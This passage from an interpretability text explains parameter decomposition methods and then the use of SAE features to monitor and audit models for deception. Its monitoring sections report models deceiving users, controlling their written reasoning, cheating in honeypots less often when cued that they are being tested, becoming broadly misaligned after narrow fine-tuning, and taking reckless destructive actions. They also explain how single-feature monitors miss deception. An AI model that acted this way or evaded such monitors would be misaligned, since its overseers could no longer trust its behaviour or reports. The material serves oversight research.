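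An earlier method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, used components that were each as large as the whole model, which took a lot of memory. It used gradients to pick a fixed number of components for each input, so researchers had to guess the right number in advance, and errors in the gradient-based scores could affect which components it picked.

### Predicting what can be removed

The 2025 method trains a second network that outputs a learned importance value g, between 0 and 1, for every piece on every input. A value of 0 means the second network predicts that removing the piece, wholly or partly, won't change the model's output, and a value of 1 means it predicts that the piece has to stay intact.

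Training tests these predictions by multiplying each piece by a mask,

mask = g + (1 − g) × r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the mask is always 1. If g is 0, the mask can be anything from 0 to 1. If g is 0.4 and r is 0.5, it is 0.7. A training step goes as follows:

1. Run the original model on an input and save the output.
2. Predict g for every piece and draw a random r for each.
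3. Run the model again with every piece multiplied by its mask.
4. Measure how far the output has moved from the original. This is the reconstruction loss.
5. Add a penalty on the importance values, the sum of gᵖ for some exponent p.
6. Adjust the pieces and the second network to reduce the total, which also includes a term that keeps the sum of the pieces close to W.

Without the penalty, the second network could output 1 for every part and never make an error. The penalty trains it to lower the value for any part that can be removed without changing the output.

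Bushnaq and colleagues tested the method on toy models whose mechanisms they knew. One model compressed five input features into two numbers. The method started with 20 pieces and used five, each matching one column of the weight matrix, while the other 15 shrank to almost zero. In another model, 50 neurons computed 100 functions, and the method found one piece per function in the matrix leading into the neurons. Several pieces shared a function when the penalty was too weak, and too strong a penalty pushed importance values well below 1 and made the reconstruction worse.

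In these toy models, each piece had its own tiny importance network, whose only input was the number v · x. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, point out that this is too little information for text. In "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", the second "bank" probably matters more than the first for what comes after "manager", but a piece can have the same v · x at both. They therefore let the importance network attend to other tokens. With this change, the method recovered the expected two-step circuit in a small transformer trained to find an earlier copy of a token and output the token that followed it.

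### Why every combination has to work

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) uses a counterexample to show that an easier test, removing all the unimportant pieces at once and checking the output, is too weak. In the counterexample, each training input gets its own component, an invented set of weights that happens to give the right output on that input. The component has an importance value of 1 on that input and 0 on all others. One last component, with a value of 0 on every input, makes all the components sum to the original weights.

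A made-up model has a single weight of 2 and three training inputs. Three invented components each have a weight of 2, and a fourth has a weight of −4, so the total is 2 + 2 + 2 − 4 = 2.

| Components kept on the first input | Resulting weight |
|---|---|
| All four | 2 |
| Only its own | 2 |
| Its own and the second input's | 4 |
| Its own and the last one | −2 |

This decomposition is a lookup table of the training data, which one can build without looking inside the model and which has nothing to do with how the model works. It uses one component per input, sums to the right weights, and exactly reproduces the output when the unimportant components are all present or all absent. The problem shows up only between these two extremes, so the method requires the output to stay the same under any combination of full and partial removals of unimportant components.

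This rule also covers pieces that cancel. If one piece adds 1 to a logit and another subtracts 1, removing either one alone changes the logit, so both count as important, even though removing both changes nothing. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat a similar case differently. Their toy circuit computes "x₂ XOR x₁ XOR x₁", where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. Removing one copy of x₁ changes the answer, but removing both leaves it equal to x₂. They count both copies as dispensable because they want the smallest circuit that gives the right answers, which leaves out computation that the full model does and then undoes.

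When pieces are redundant, like the name movers and their backups, the definition doesn't settle which one is important. If either of two pieces is enough, giving one an importance value of 1 and the other a value of 0 keeps the output right under every permitted mask, whichever piece gets the 1. A piece with a value of 0 can therefore be one that would be essential if the other were missing.

### Adding up explanations of single inputs

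The any-combination rule matters most for moving from single inputs to the whole model. Let S₁ be the set of pieces that are important on input x₁, and S₂ the set for x₂. If the rule holds, then

output on x₁ with S₁ ≈ output on x₁ with S₁ and S₂ combined,

and likewise for x₂. The pieces found only in S₂ are unimportant on x₁, so leaving them switched on does no harm. If S₁ contains A and B and S₂ contains B and C, a model made of A, B and C should handle both inputs. In the lookup table, combining the sets for two inputs gives a weight of 4 instead of 2, and both outputs are wrong.

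Researchers could then explain a few prompts about closing brackets, combine the sets to explain bracket closing in general, and move on to larger parts of the model's behaviour. They wouldn't average the sets, so the combined set would still fully include a piece that matters on very few inputs.

The combined set still only lists pieces that suffice for certain inputs and doesn't explain how they work together. Bushnaq and colleagues trace influence between pieces with attribution graphs, but they note that such a graph alone isn't enough to compute the model's output. The set also keeps growing as inputs are added, until it contains every piece the model ever uses.

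Combining explanations only requires robustness to masks that switch on pieces other inputs need, not to every possible mask. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest focusing future searches for harmful masks on this kind. They say it is unclear whether their current decomposition is robust enough for explanations to be combined.

### Searching for harmful masks

Random masks rarely produce the most damaging combination of pieces. Suppose 100 pieces have an importance value of 0 on some input. Half of them add 0.1 to a logit and half subtract 0.1, so together they contribute nothing. Random masks typically leave a total within about 0.3 of zero, but a mask that keeps all the positive pieces and removes all the negative ones leaves a total of 5.

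The 2026 method, adversarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), therefore adds a search for bad masks. It computes how the reconstruction loss changes with each r, moves every r in the direction that increases the loss, and repeats. Training then adjusts the pieces and the importance network to keep the loss low under the masks this search finds. Random and adversarial masks get equal weight in training. Bushnaq and colleagues found that without the adversarial masks in training, a search could produce masks that made the model worse than random guessing.

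An unlimited search would be too strict. Models with overlapping features contain many mechanisms that are idle on a given input but still add small errors to the output. These errors mostly cancel, as in the example with 100 pieces, but a search that picked out all the positive ones would make every idle mechanism look important. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore use the same r for a piece in every text in a batch when they test the finished decomposition, so the search has to find combinations that damage the output across many texts.

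VPD also penalizes pieces for being important too often. If N is the sum of gᵖ for one piece over all tokens in a batch, the extra cost is proportional to

N × log₂(1 + N).

A piece with a value of 1 on 8 tokens has a penalty of 8 × log₂ 9, or 25.4. Two pieces with a value of 1 on 4 tokens each have a combined penalty of 2 × 4 × log₂ 5, or 18.6. The ordinary penalty is 8 in both cases. The extra term pushes training to separate unrelated mechanisms that happen to fit into one piece, a problem in some earlier decompositions.

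Finally, VPD replaces the many tiny importance networks with one large transformer, which reads the input to every weight matrix at every token, including tokens that come later in the text. The dimensions that Bushnaq and colleagues list imply that this transformer has roughly 540 million parameters, about eight times as many as the language model they decomposed. Even if each piece is simple, the rule for when it matters is stored in this much larger network.

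### Results on a small language model

That language model has four layers and 67 million parameters. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed its 24 attention and multilayer perceptron matrices, but not the parts that convert tokens to vectors and back. The decomposition used 9,972 of the 38,912 available pieces. On average, 205 of these, or about 2%, had an importance value above 0 at a given token position.

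They measured how well the model predicts text when they keep different amounts of each piece. The loss is the average negative log probability of the actual next token, so lower is better. The last column gives the fraction of its original training run the model had completed when it reached the same loss.

| What is kept | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
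| Every piece in full | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| A random amount of each piece, from its importance value up to all of it | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with a value above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with a value above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each piece multiplied by its importance value | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only pieces with a value above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Keeping only about 2% of the pieces at each position raises the loss by 0.23, which lowers the typical probability of the right token by about a fifth. That is a good result for such a small fraction. But the other 98% together still contribute something useful, because keeping random amounts of them gives a lower loss than removing them all.

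Bushnaq and colleagues could have made some of these numbers look better by training directly on the case where only the important pieces remain. They write that this would give almost perfect reconstruction, but the lookup table also does perfectly in that case.

The number of pieces in use also hardly depends on how many are available, whereas larger SAEs tend to split features into rarer ones. Bushnaq and colleagues trained versions of VPD with half to four times the usual number of pieces, and in every version between 6,500 and 7,000 were active at least once per million tokens. A strong importance penalty had seemed to cause splitting in one of the 2025 toy models, but the announcement post for VPD, also titled *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, attributes this to a bug involving negative importance values. In the comments, one of the researchers concedes that the method would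 struggle to tell circuits apart if many in the same layer were all in use on every token, because it relies on differences between inputs.

### How unimportant are the unimportant pieces?

The results of the adversarial test are much worse. Bushnaq and colleagues ran the search for harmful masks on 128 texts and measured the KL divergence between the masked model's output and the original's.

| Steps of search | Divergence |
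|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. Enough searching can therefore make the model far worse than a uniform guess without altering anything that the importance network marks as necessary.

This contradicts the strict definition, under which unimportant pieces can be removed in any combination. The results support the weaker claim that removing random amounts of the unimportant pieces usually does little damage. That is some reassurance for a person who wants to switch off one unimportant piece on one prompt, but someone who plans to remove hundreds of selected pieces should test that particular combination first.

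Bushnaq and colleagues respond that the decomposition needs to withstand only the ablations people are likely to perform, such as removing all the pieces for biology and expecting the model to behave normally on other subjects. They don't consider complete robustness desirable. A mask like the biology one is unlikely to match the accidental errors that a long search exploits. This standard is reasonable, but the collapse is still some cause for concern. The search had to use the same r for each piece in all 128 texts, so its masks couldn't be specific to a single text. They might still be specific to that batch, and running them on new texts would test this. Bushnaq and colleagues expect that much higher robustness is achievable.

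A search can also miss harmful masks. Hadad and colleagues avoid this uncertainty by using software that proves properties of neural networks. For a given circuit, it can prove that the output stays within a set distance of the full model's output, whatever values the rest of the network takes within a continuous range. They found that tiny perturbations could break circuits that other methods had checked only on sampled values. Their experiments used standard image models, so we can't yet expect this kind of proof for a decomposed language model.

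### Six pieces or 150

In the text "The princess lost her crown", the small language model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". To find which pieces matter for this prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues kept the pieces fixed and learned new importance values for it alone. They did this once with random and adversarial masks and once by multiplying each piece by its importance value. The first method is stricter and selected 150 pieces, while the second selected six.

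| Masks used in the test | Probability of "her" with six pieces | With 150 pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces multiplied by their new values | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Random masks | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Adversarial masks | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

Four of the six pieces carry the information that the princess is female from "princess" to "lost", and the other two respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely. The six also work on "The lady lost her crown". They make "her" more likely than the full model does, probably because much of the effect of the model's other pieces is to support competing words. Adversarial masks restore some of those other pieces without the ones that normally counteract them, and the probability of "her" falls to almost zero.

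The six pieces are therefore one way to produce the answer, but they don't show which parts the model can do without. Bushnaq and colleagues think most methods for finding circuits have the same weakness, since few test adversarial combinations. Even the 150 pieces aren't a complete explanation, because adversarial masks still lower the probability from 0.586 to 0.443.

For "The prince lost his crown", the stricter method selected 160 pieces, including 95 of the 150 it had selected for the first sentence, at the same positions. Such overlap would help combine explanations of different sentences, but it doesn't by itself show that the combined set works on both.

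A second example shows how much the effect of a removal depends on what else is present. After "< u , v", the model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing the pieces that write the output of the second layer's attention at "v" lowers it to 0.015. But when Bushnaq and colleagues first switched off everything outside their selected set, removing the same kind of pieces left the probability at about 1. When they instead applied adversarial masks to everything outside the set, the removal lowered it to 0.021. An experimenter who tested only the isolated circuit would have wrongly concluded that this attention output was irrelevant to the prediction.

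### Active, important, or both

Like an SAE feature, a piece can be active on an input without being important there. Its activity is the number it reads from the activation, scaled by the length of the direction it writes:

activity = |u| × (v · x).

A piece's activity is measured locally, at one matrix, while its importance value predicts whether the final output depends on it. A piece can read a large value and write a large vector that later layers cancel, so it may be highly active and have an importance value near 0. Pieces also pick up small amounts of activity from unrelated content because their directions overlap.

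The two measures often agree. One piece in the third layer responds mainly to verbs. In "I'd like to do something like this", it is strongly active on "do" and the first "like", with an importance value of 1 on both. On the second "like", which isn't a verb, its activity is low and its importance value is 0. By contrast, two attention pieces that make the model attend to recent tokens are important on almost every token (96.7% and 99.8%).

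An importance value also differs from the per-input effect used so far. It has no sign, since a piece that pushes the model away from the right answer is just as necessary for reproducing the model's output as one that helps. It covers the whole output distribution, so a researcher can't tell from it which word depends on the piece. It is also a poor measure of the effect's size, since two pieces with a value of 1 might shift a logit by 0.5 and 5 respectively.

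The values are close to binary partly because of the penalty, whose exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. A value of 1 always adds 1 to the penalty, but a value of 0.1 adds 0.1² = 0.01 at the start and 0.1^0.4 = 0.40 at the end. Because small values end up adding so much for their size, training tends to push them to 0 or raise them close to 1.

Real effects don't divide neatly into important and unimportant, so the dividing line depends on how heavily the researchers weight the penalty against accuracy. With a stronger penalty, more pieces with modest effects would end up at 0. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest instead training a network to predict a cutoff for each piece, so that a user could choose between a short, rough description of what happens on an input and a longer, more accurate one. Until such a network exists, anyone who needs to know how much a piece matters has to remove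 it and measure the effect.

### Different runs and larger models

The pieces also depend on the training run. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with different random seeds and matched each piece to its closest counterpart, the average cosine similarity was 0.28, compared with 0.01 for untrained pieces. When compared separately, the directions that pieces read and write were more similar, at about 0.5. Transcoders trained in the usual way reached 0.81 for one layer at a time. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a network may have many equally valid decompositions. If so, an importance value describes a piece of one decomposition, and another run may divide the same computation differently.

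Their automatic labels need checking too. They changed the model's use of emoticons by editing a single piece by hand, but *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition* (2026) later found that rescaling a piece labelled as German in the same decomposition also damaged the model's Italian.

It is uncertain whether the method will work on models of the size people use. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) trained VPD on single weight matrices from larger models and had a language model judge the pieces. They gave the judge four texts on which one piece was important and one text on which a different piece was, and asked it to pick the odd one out. With VPD's pieces of a matrix from Gemma-2-2B, the judge was right 20% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. With pieces from their own method, it was right 62% of the time.

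Cao and colleagues argue that VPD's training signal is too weak in deep models because it comes from changes in the final output, many layers away. Their method instead trains the pieces to reproduce the matrix's output, and ties each piece to a feature like those in an SAE. Training VPD's pieces to reproduce the matrix's output as well improved them, which supports this explanation. Still, VPD has several settings that need careful tuning for each new model, so a poor result from one attempt on one matrix isn't conclusive.

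The two methods also have different aims. The odd-one-out test measures whether a piece is important on similar texts, not whether it can be removed on all others. Cao and colleagues dropped VPD's ablation losses because they found mixed or negative effects. Their pieces may be easier to label, but their training doesn't ensure that inactive pieces can be removed in any combination. Without that, there is no reason to expect explanations of single inputs to combine into an explanation of the whole network.

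## Monitoring and auditing with single features

Developers can't always tell from a model's text whether it is deceiving a user. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its published report on tests of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models the company has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Safety teams therefore also look at internal features. They can monitor a few while the model is in use, or search through many in an audit before release.

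### What an alarm shows

Suppose a feature labelled "deception" fires while a model writes an answer. A safety team could conclude that the answer is deceptive, that the feature is driving this answer, or that it drives deceptive answers in general. Each conclusion needs different evidence. To trust the feature as a detector, the team has to know how often it fires on deceptive answers and on honest ones. To show that it drives this answer, they have to remove it on this input and see whether the answer becomes less likely. To support the general claim, they have to repeat that experiment on many inputs and measure how much the effects vary.

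Even a good detector gives mostly false alarms when its target is rare. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 answers are deceptive, and the feature fires on 90% of the deceptive answers and 1% of the honest ones. It fires on 90 deceptive answers and 999 honest ones, so only about 8% of the alarms are correct. When the feature does not fire, the chance that the answer is deceptive falls from 0.1% to about 0.01%.

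If the feature is inactive at every token, the team knows without an experiment that removing it would have had no effect, so in that sense the feature didn't drive the answer. They still don't know that the answer is honest, because the SAE may divide deception among several features or leave part of it in the reconstruction error. An inactive feature can also matter because it is off, as with Claude 3.5 Haiku's "can't answer" features.

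### Choosing features by attribution

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In 2025, OpenAI researchers looked for the cause by comparing a model before and after such fine-tuning. They selected the SAE features whose activity had changed most, steered with each one, and had a language model grade the completions. Several of these features seemed to represent personas. The one with the strongest influence on misalignment represented a toxic persona.

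*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes two limitations of this approach. It requires two closely related models, only one of which misbehaves. The features whose activity changes most between them also may not be the ones that cause the behaviour, and there are too many others to test by steering, since OpenAI's SAEs typically have 2 million features.

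Their alternative works on a single model:

1. Find prompts that the model sometimes answers acceptably and sometimes doesn't, and sample a completion of each kind.
2. For each feature, estimate how much less likely the unwanted completion would become if the feature took its average value at the prompt's tokens.
3. Make the same estimate for the acceptable completion, and subtract it from the first.
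4. Average the differences over tokens and pairs of completions, and keep the 100 features with the highest averages.

The estimates are ordinary attribution scores for mean ablation, so they can be wrong where the output saturates.

Suppose feature A is 2 above its average on some prompt. Each unit of A adds 0.3 to the log probability of the unwanted completion and subtracts 0.1 from that of the acceptable one, so its scores are 0.6 and −0.2, and the difference is 0.8. Feature B is 5 above its average and adds 0.2 per unit to both completions, so both of its scores are 1 and the difference is 0. If fine-tuning had raised A by 1 and B by 5, a ranking by change in activity would put B first, although B does not favour the unwanted completion over the acceptable one.

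Both completions in a pair follow the same prompt, and a language model's activations at one token don't depend on later tokens, so every feature has the same values on the prompt whichever completion follows. The scores differ only because the gradients differ. An alarm based on feature activity in the prompt could warn that the model might misbehave, but it couldn't identify the completions in which it did.

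A feature can also get a high score without firing. Dupre la Tour and Mossing ignore the SAE's encoder and measure the activation's projection onto the feature's direction. This projection can differ from its average even at tokens where the SAE sets the feature's coefficient to zero. A team that wanted to use the listed features as alarms would have to check separately how often each one fires.

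### One feature behind two kinds of bad answer

Dupre la Tour and Mossing first tested the method on a model that OpenAI had fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information and that had become broadly misaligned. They used 35 pairs of completions. Many of the top 100 features had directions close to those of output tokens obviously related to misalignment, such as "outrage" for the top feature, "murdering" for the second and "fraudulent" for the fourth.

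They then steered with each feature, subtracting it in the misaligned model to see whether bad behaviour became rarer and adding it in a separate, well-behaved model to see whether bad behaviour appeared. GPT-5 graded the new completions. The comparison group was the 100 features whose activity differed most between the two models. In both tests, more of the features chosen by attribution had an effect, and their average effect was larger.

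The second test used 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. Attribution again beat activation differences. To the researchers' surprise, the same feature ranked first in both tests. Adding it to a well-behaved model increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than any other feature on either list.

GPT-5 described the texts that activate this feature as long-form political argumentation about policy, ideology and government, but it described the completions that the feature produces under steering as provocative and aggressive, often with violent rhetoric. Dupre la Tour and Mossing named it the "provocative" feature. Someone who labelled features only by the texts that activate them would have had little reason to include this one in a misalignment monitor. If they had, it would probably have caused false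 alarms on opinion columns.

Steering a well-behaved model by adding the feature shows that the feature can cause misaligned answers, but not that it caused any of the 35 original answers. Subtracting a feature in the misaligned model comes closer to showing that, because this model already gives misaligned answers. But the result is still an average over newly sampled completions, and steering that works on average can have the opposite effect on individual prompts.

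The researchers computed an attribution score for every feature on every completion, but they report only the ranking after averaging. Publishing the spread of the top feature's scores over the 35 pairs would have taken no extra runs, and would have shown whether the feature contributed to most of the misaligned answers or very strongly to a few. They could then have checked these estimates by ablating the feature, with one extra run per completion.

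The ranking would also miss any feature that matters only on prompts where the model always misbehaves. Those prompts have no acceptable completion to compare with, so they are excluded.

### Feature interventions in system cards

Anthropic uses internal features to investigate whether evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, changes how its models behave. If a model behaves well only because it represents the situation as a test, it will behave worse outside tests than its results suggest.

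Anthropic scored every transcript from an automated behavioural audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, which was released in November 2026. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, describes the procedure. An investigator with interpretability tools examines the model's internal states in each transcript, and a judge model gives a score from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the evidence connects the model's evaluation awareness to a concrete choice it made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

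A score of 6 means the judge thinks, based on the evidence, that the awareness influenced behaviour on one particular input. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the awareness's effect on behaviour. The percentage would be the same whether awareness improved the model's conduct in all of those transcripts or improved it in half and worsened it in the rest. Anthropic could estimate the effect by suppressing the representation and rerunning the same audit scenarios.

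peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured an effect of this kind by changing the prompt instead of a feature. The test used a honeypot, an environment that tempts a model to cheat. Adding a line which said that the environment was part of a benchmark reduced Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of attempts to 7%. For Fable 5.1 the same line made little difference (57% and 53%).

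Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model in each version, so the two sets of numbers are comparable. Between versions 5.1 and 5.2, the share of transcripts with influential awareness rose only from 35% to 43%, while the effect of the added line rose from 4 to 27 percentage points. The honeypot is a single, very artificial environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative. Still, the results suggest that the share of transcripts in which awareness seems to matter is a poor measure of how much it matters.

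Measuring effects like these on a single input takes many attempts. Whether a model cheats varies between attempts at the same task, so the effect on each input is a difference between two rates. With 100 attempts under each condition and rates like Fable 5.2's, the standard error would be about 5 percentage points. Pooling many scenarios gives a precise average for the same effort, which probably helps explain why developers report averages.

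Anthropic reports in its June 2026 card for Mythos 5 that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal, and that interpretability analyses indicate it represents these actions as transgressive while taking them. The representation evidently wasn't enough to prevent those actions. It may have prevented others or had no influence at all, and researchers would have to suppress it to find out.

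For the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic combined detection with estimates of effect. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods in that model's card, says researchers trained an SAE on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, then used gradient attribution to find causally important features, with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". *Section 4b*, another summary of the card, describes a pipeline that periodically sampled training transcripts and checked them for features linked to deception, distress and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). This kind of search only requires that the features fire on the right transcripts.

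The clearest intervention is in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, where Anthropic describes SAE features as one of several practical tools for investigating the model's behaviour. Inhibiting the model's representations of evaluation awareness modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour in automated audits, especially cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts, but had limited effects on other evaluations (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*).

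These increases are averages over audits, and Anthropic gives two explanations for them. The model may be more willing to help with misuse when nothing suggests a test, in which case the audits underestimate the risk. Or the model may consider whether a request is a test as part of recognizing misuse, which it would also do in real use. thezvi writes that the second explanation shouldn't be very hard to test. One way would be to compare the effect of inhibition on obviously artificial requests and on realistic ones. If inhibition increases compliance equally on both, the representation is probably part of how the model recognizes misuse.

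The steering may also have removed only some of the model's awareness of being tested. thezvi reports that it made the model mention being tested less often but sometimes had little effect on unspoken awareness. If much of the awareness remained, the modest increases understate its influence.

In 2025, Anthropic ran similar experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Hua explains in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that SAE features related to evaluations fired more often as the model's later training progressed, and that researchers steered along them to test their influence. One of these features was labelled "AI safety". Steering along a feature this broad could affect behaviour in ways unrelated to recognizing a test, so a change in average behaviour wouldn't by itself show that test awareness was responsible.

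### Information that a model represents but doesn't use

A model can represent something accurately and still answer as if it didn't. In *Represented but Ignored*, Peng and Nuchged (2026) show this with prosody, which is the pitch, timing and loudness of speech. Prosody can turn the same words into a question or a statement and can make them sound happy or sad. Peng and Nuchged tested four language models that accept audio, using recordings with matched words so that only prosody distinguished the classes.

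To see what a model represented, they took its internal state just before the answer, at each layer, and converted it directly into scores for words such as "question" and "statement". To see how much of this information reached the answer, they compared three conditions. The model received the audio, a transcript without any cue, or a transcript that stated the cue in words. From the share of cases recognized in each condition they computed

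recovery = (audio − plain transcript) / (transcript with cue − plain transcript).

If a model recognizes 20% of questions from the plain transcript, 100% with the written cue and 44% from the audio, recovery is (44 − 20)/(100 − 20), or 30%.

In eight of eleven combinations of model and dataset, the internal scores separated the classes well, with an AUC between 0.81 and 1.00. In seven of those eight, the model's answers reflected only part of this information or none of it. The most extreme case was DeSTA2.5-Audio, where a simple classifier applied to the model's internal state could distinguish questions from statements without error, but the model answered "statement" for every clip unless the cue was written out.

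How much a single model used its internal representation of emotion also varied between datasets. Audio-Flamingo-3 recovered 92% of the available range on one collection of emotional speech and 43% on another, although its internal state separated the emotions well in both. A team that tested only the first collection would have concluded that the representation almost fully determines the answer.

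Peng and Nuchged next checked whether the unused information could influence the answer. They built a steering vector from each pair of classes and added it just before the answer. This moved the output in the expected direction in all 18 combinations of model and contrast they tested. The response was weakest for DeSTA2.5-Audio on questions versus statements, which is consistent with the signal being strong but the output being barely sensitive to it.

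A small number of SAE features had the same effect. In each combination, 33 to 102 features accounted for 95% of the total attribution. Pushing these features towards their typical values for one class raised the share of that class that the model recognized to at least 99% in 17 of the 18 combinations. For DeSTA2.5-Audio, the share of questions recognized rose from 3% to 100%.

But a model would also recognize 100% of the questions if it answered "question" every time. Peng and Nuchged found that strong interventions made the model label some clips of the other class as questions too, so they describe the effect as a bias towards one answer rather than a correction of the model's judgement. The experiment also shows why steering is weak evidence about ordinary behaviour. These features can control the answer when amplified, but the model makes little use of the information they carry on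 unmodified inputs.

### Features that matter later

A feature can also seem unused because researchers look for its effect before the position where it matters. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, give two reasons why models learn features that don't help predict the next token. First, later positions can read the feature through attention, so training rewards the model for computing it in advance. Second, a model applies the same weights at every position, so a feature that is useful at some positions also appears at others, where it may serve no purpose.

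One study separated three sources of training signal in a small transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello: the next prediction, later predictions, and shared weights. Some squares don't affect which moves are legal next. For the features that represented these squares, the signal directly from the next prediction had no detectable influence, but the other two signals did. The model still represented these squares, though less accurately than the squares that mattered immediately.

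Preparing for later tokens can be important. Rofin and colleagues trained small models on children's stories and found that blocking the part of the training signal that rewards this preparation gave an average loss of 3.29, compared with 2.53 for ordinary training.

For SAE features in Gemma-2-2B, they measured the balance between immediate and later effects. They removed a feature at one token where it was active and recorded the KL divergence of the model's predictions at that position and at every later one. The ratio is

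Q = sum of divergences for later predictions / divergence for the next prediction.

If removing a feature changes the next prediction by 0.01 and each of the 50 predictions after it by 0.002, then Q is (50 × 0.002)/0.01 = 10. An experimenter who measured only the next token would miss about 91% of the total effect.

Features related to code and other formal text were more likely than others to have a very high or very low Q. One standard deviation corresponded to a factor of about 5 for these features and 3.4 for the rest. For instance, an opening bracket in a program may have little effect on the next word but a large effect on the line where it closes.

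A high Q doesn't mean that a feature stores a plan. Rofin and colleagues trained a simple predictor to guess tokens up to several positions ahead from the model's current activation, and the predictor relied less on high-Q features than on low-Q ones. A deception monitor that fires early in an answer may therefore have detected something the model will use later, but the delay alone is no evidence that the model has already planned what it will write. To find out whether the feature matters, a safety team has to measure its effect over the whole answer.

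### When a monitor needs to know about effects

A feature can be used for detection even if it has no causal effect. Variation in its effect therefore doesn't matter, as long as the feature fires on the right inputs. Feature-based detectors are most useful when the output doesn't reveal what the model represents. For example, an alarm on DeSTA2.5-Audio's internal state would identify every question that the model calls a statement in its output.

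The variation does matter if the team wants to catch bad behaviour and not just the model's representation of it. A feature for transgressive actions could fire when a model steals a password, when it refuses to, and when it writes a crime story. To tell these cases apart, the team needs to look at the model's output as well as the feature.

A monitor based on a single feature can also miss deception. If removing the feature would prevent deception on every input, the model could never deceive while the feature was inactive, because an inactive feature is the same as a removed one. The monitor would then catch every case. But if the model still gives some deceptive answers after the feature is removed, it has another way to produce them. More training or an unfamiliar prompt could then turn the feature off without stopping the deception, so a good record on past transcripts is weaker evidence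 that the monitor will catch future cases.

A monitor's hardest task is to find the inputs on which the feature drives the output. A team would need these inputs to explain an incident or to decide where suppressing the feature would help. Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers, and the team counts the feature as driving an answer if removing it would lower the answer's log probability by at least 1. As before, the effect is approximately the feature's strength times the output's sensitivity to it.

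| Answers | Strength | Sensitivity | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,500 | 0 | any | 0 |
| 240 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 160 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 60 | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 40 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Suppose the feature fires on 500 answers and drives 100 of them. A gradient-based estimate of the effect misses 10 of these 100 because the output is saturated, and wrongly includes 20 others. The team can choose between four rules.

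| The alarm sounds if | Answers flagged | Hits | False alarms | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The feature fires | 500 | 100 | 400 | 0 |
| Its strength is at least 4 | 300 | 60 | 240 | 40 |
| Its estimated effect is at least 1 | 110 | 90 | 20 | 10 |
| Its measured effect is at least 1 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Only 20% of the alarms are correct when the team relies on the feature firing. Requiring a stronger activation doesn't improve this figure, because activation strength doesn't predict sensitivity, and it misses 40 of the 100 answers. The same feature could still be an excellent detector of deception. If 450 of the 500 answers on which it fires are deceptive, 90% of its alarms correctly warn of deception.

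The last rule requires removing the feature and rerunning the model, but only on the 500 answers where the feature fires, since by this measure it can't have an effect anywhere else. Each run takes fairly little compute because the team already has the answer's text and only needs to calculate how likely the model would have been to produce it without the feature.

Such a test covers only the exact wording of the answer. Without the feature, the model might still deceive the user with different wording, and the team would have to sample new answers to find out. Like any test that removes a single feature, it also misses a feature if others make up for its removal.

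## Editing a model where a feature seems to matter

A developer who finds the part of a model that seems to cause a false or dangerous answer may want to change that part permanently. Developers can apply a steering vector to some prompts and not others, but an edit to the weights applies to every input, even if the evidence for it came from only a few.

### Tracing a fact and rewriting it

The best-known early method changes single facts, such as the location of the Space Needle. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, first looked for where a model stores a fact. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching with three runs:

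1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in downtown" and save the activations.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the vectors for "Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" less likely.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one of the saved activations.

The tracing effect is the probability of "Seattle" in the third run minus its probability in the second. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the right answer's probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, raised it by 8.7 points. Most of this effect came from multilayer perceptrons in the middle layers, so Meng and colleagues proposed that these layers store facts about the subject.

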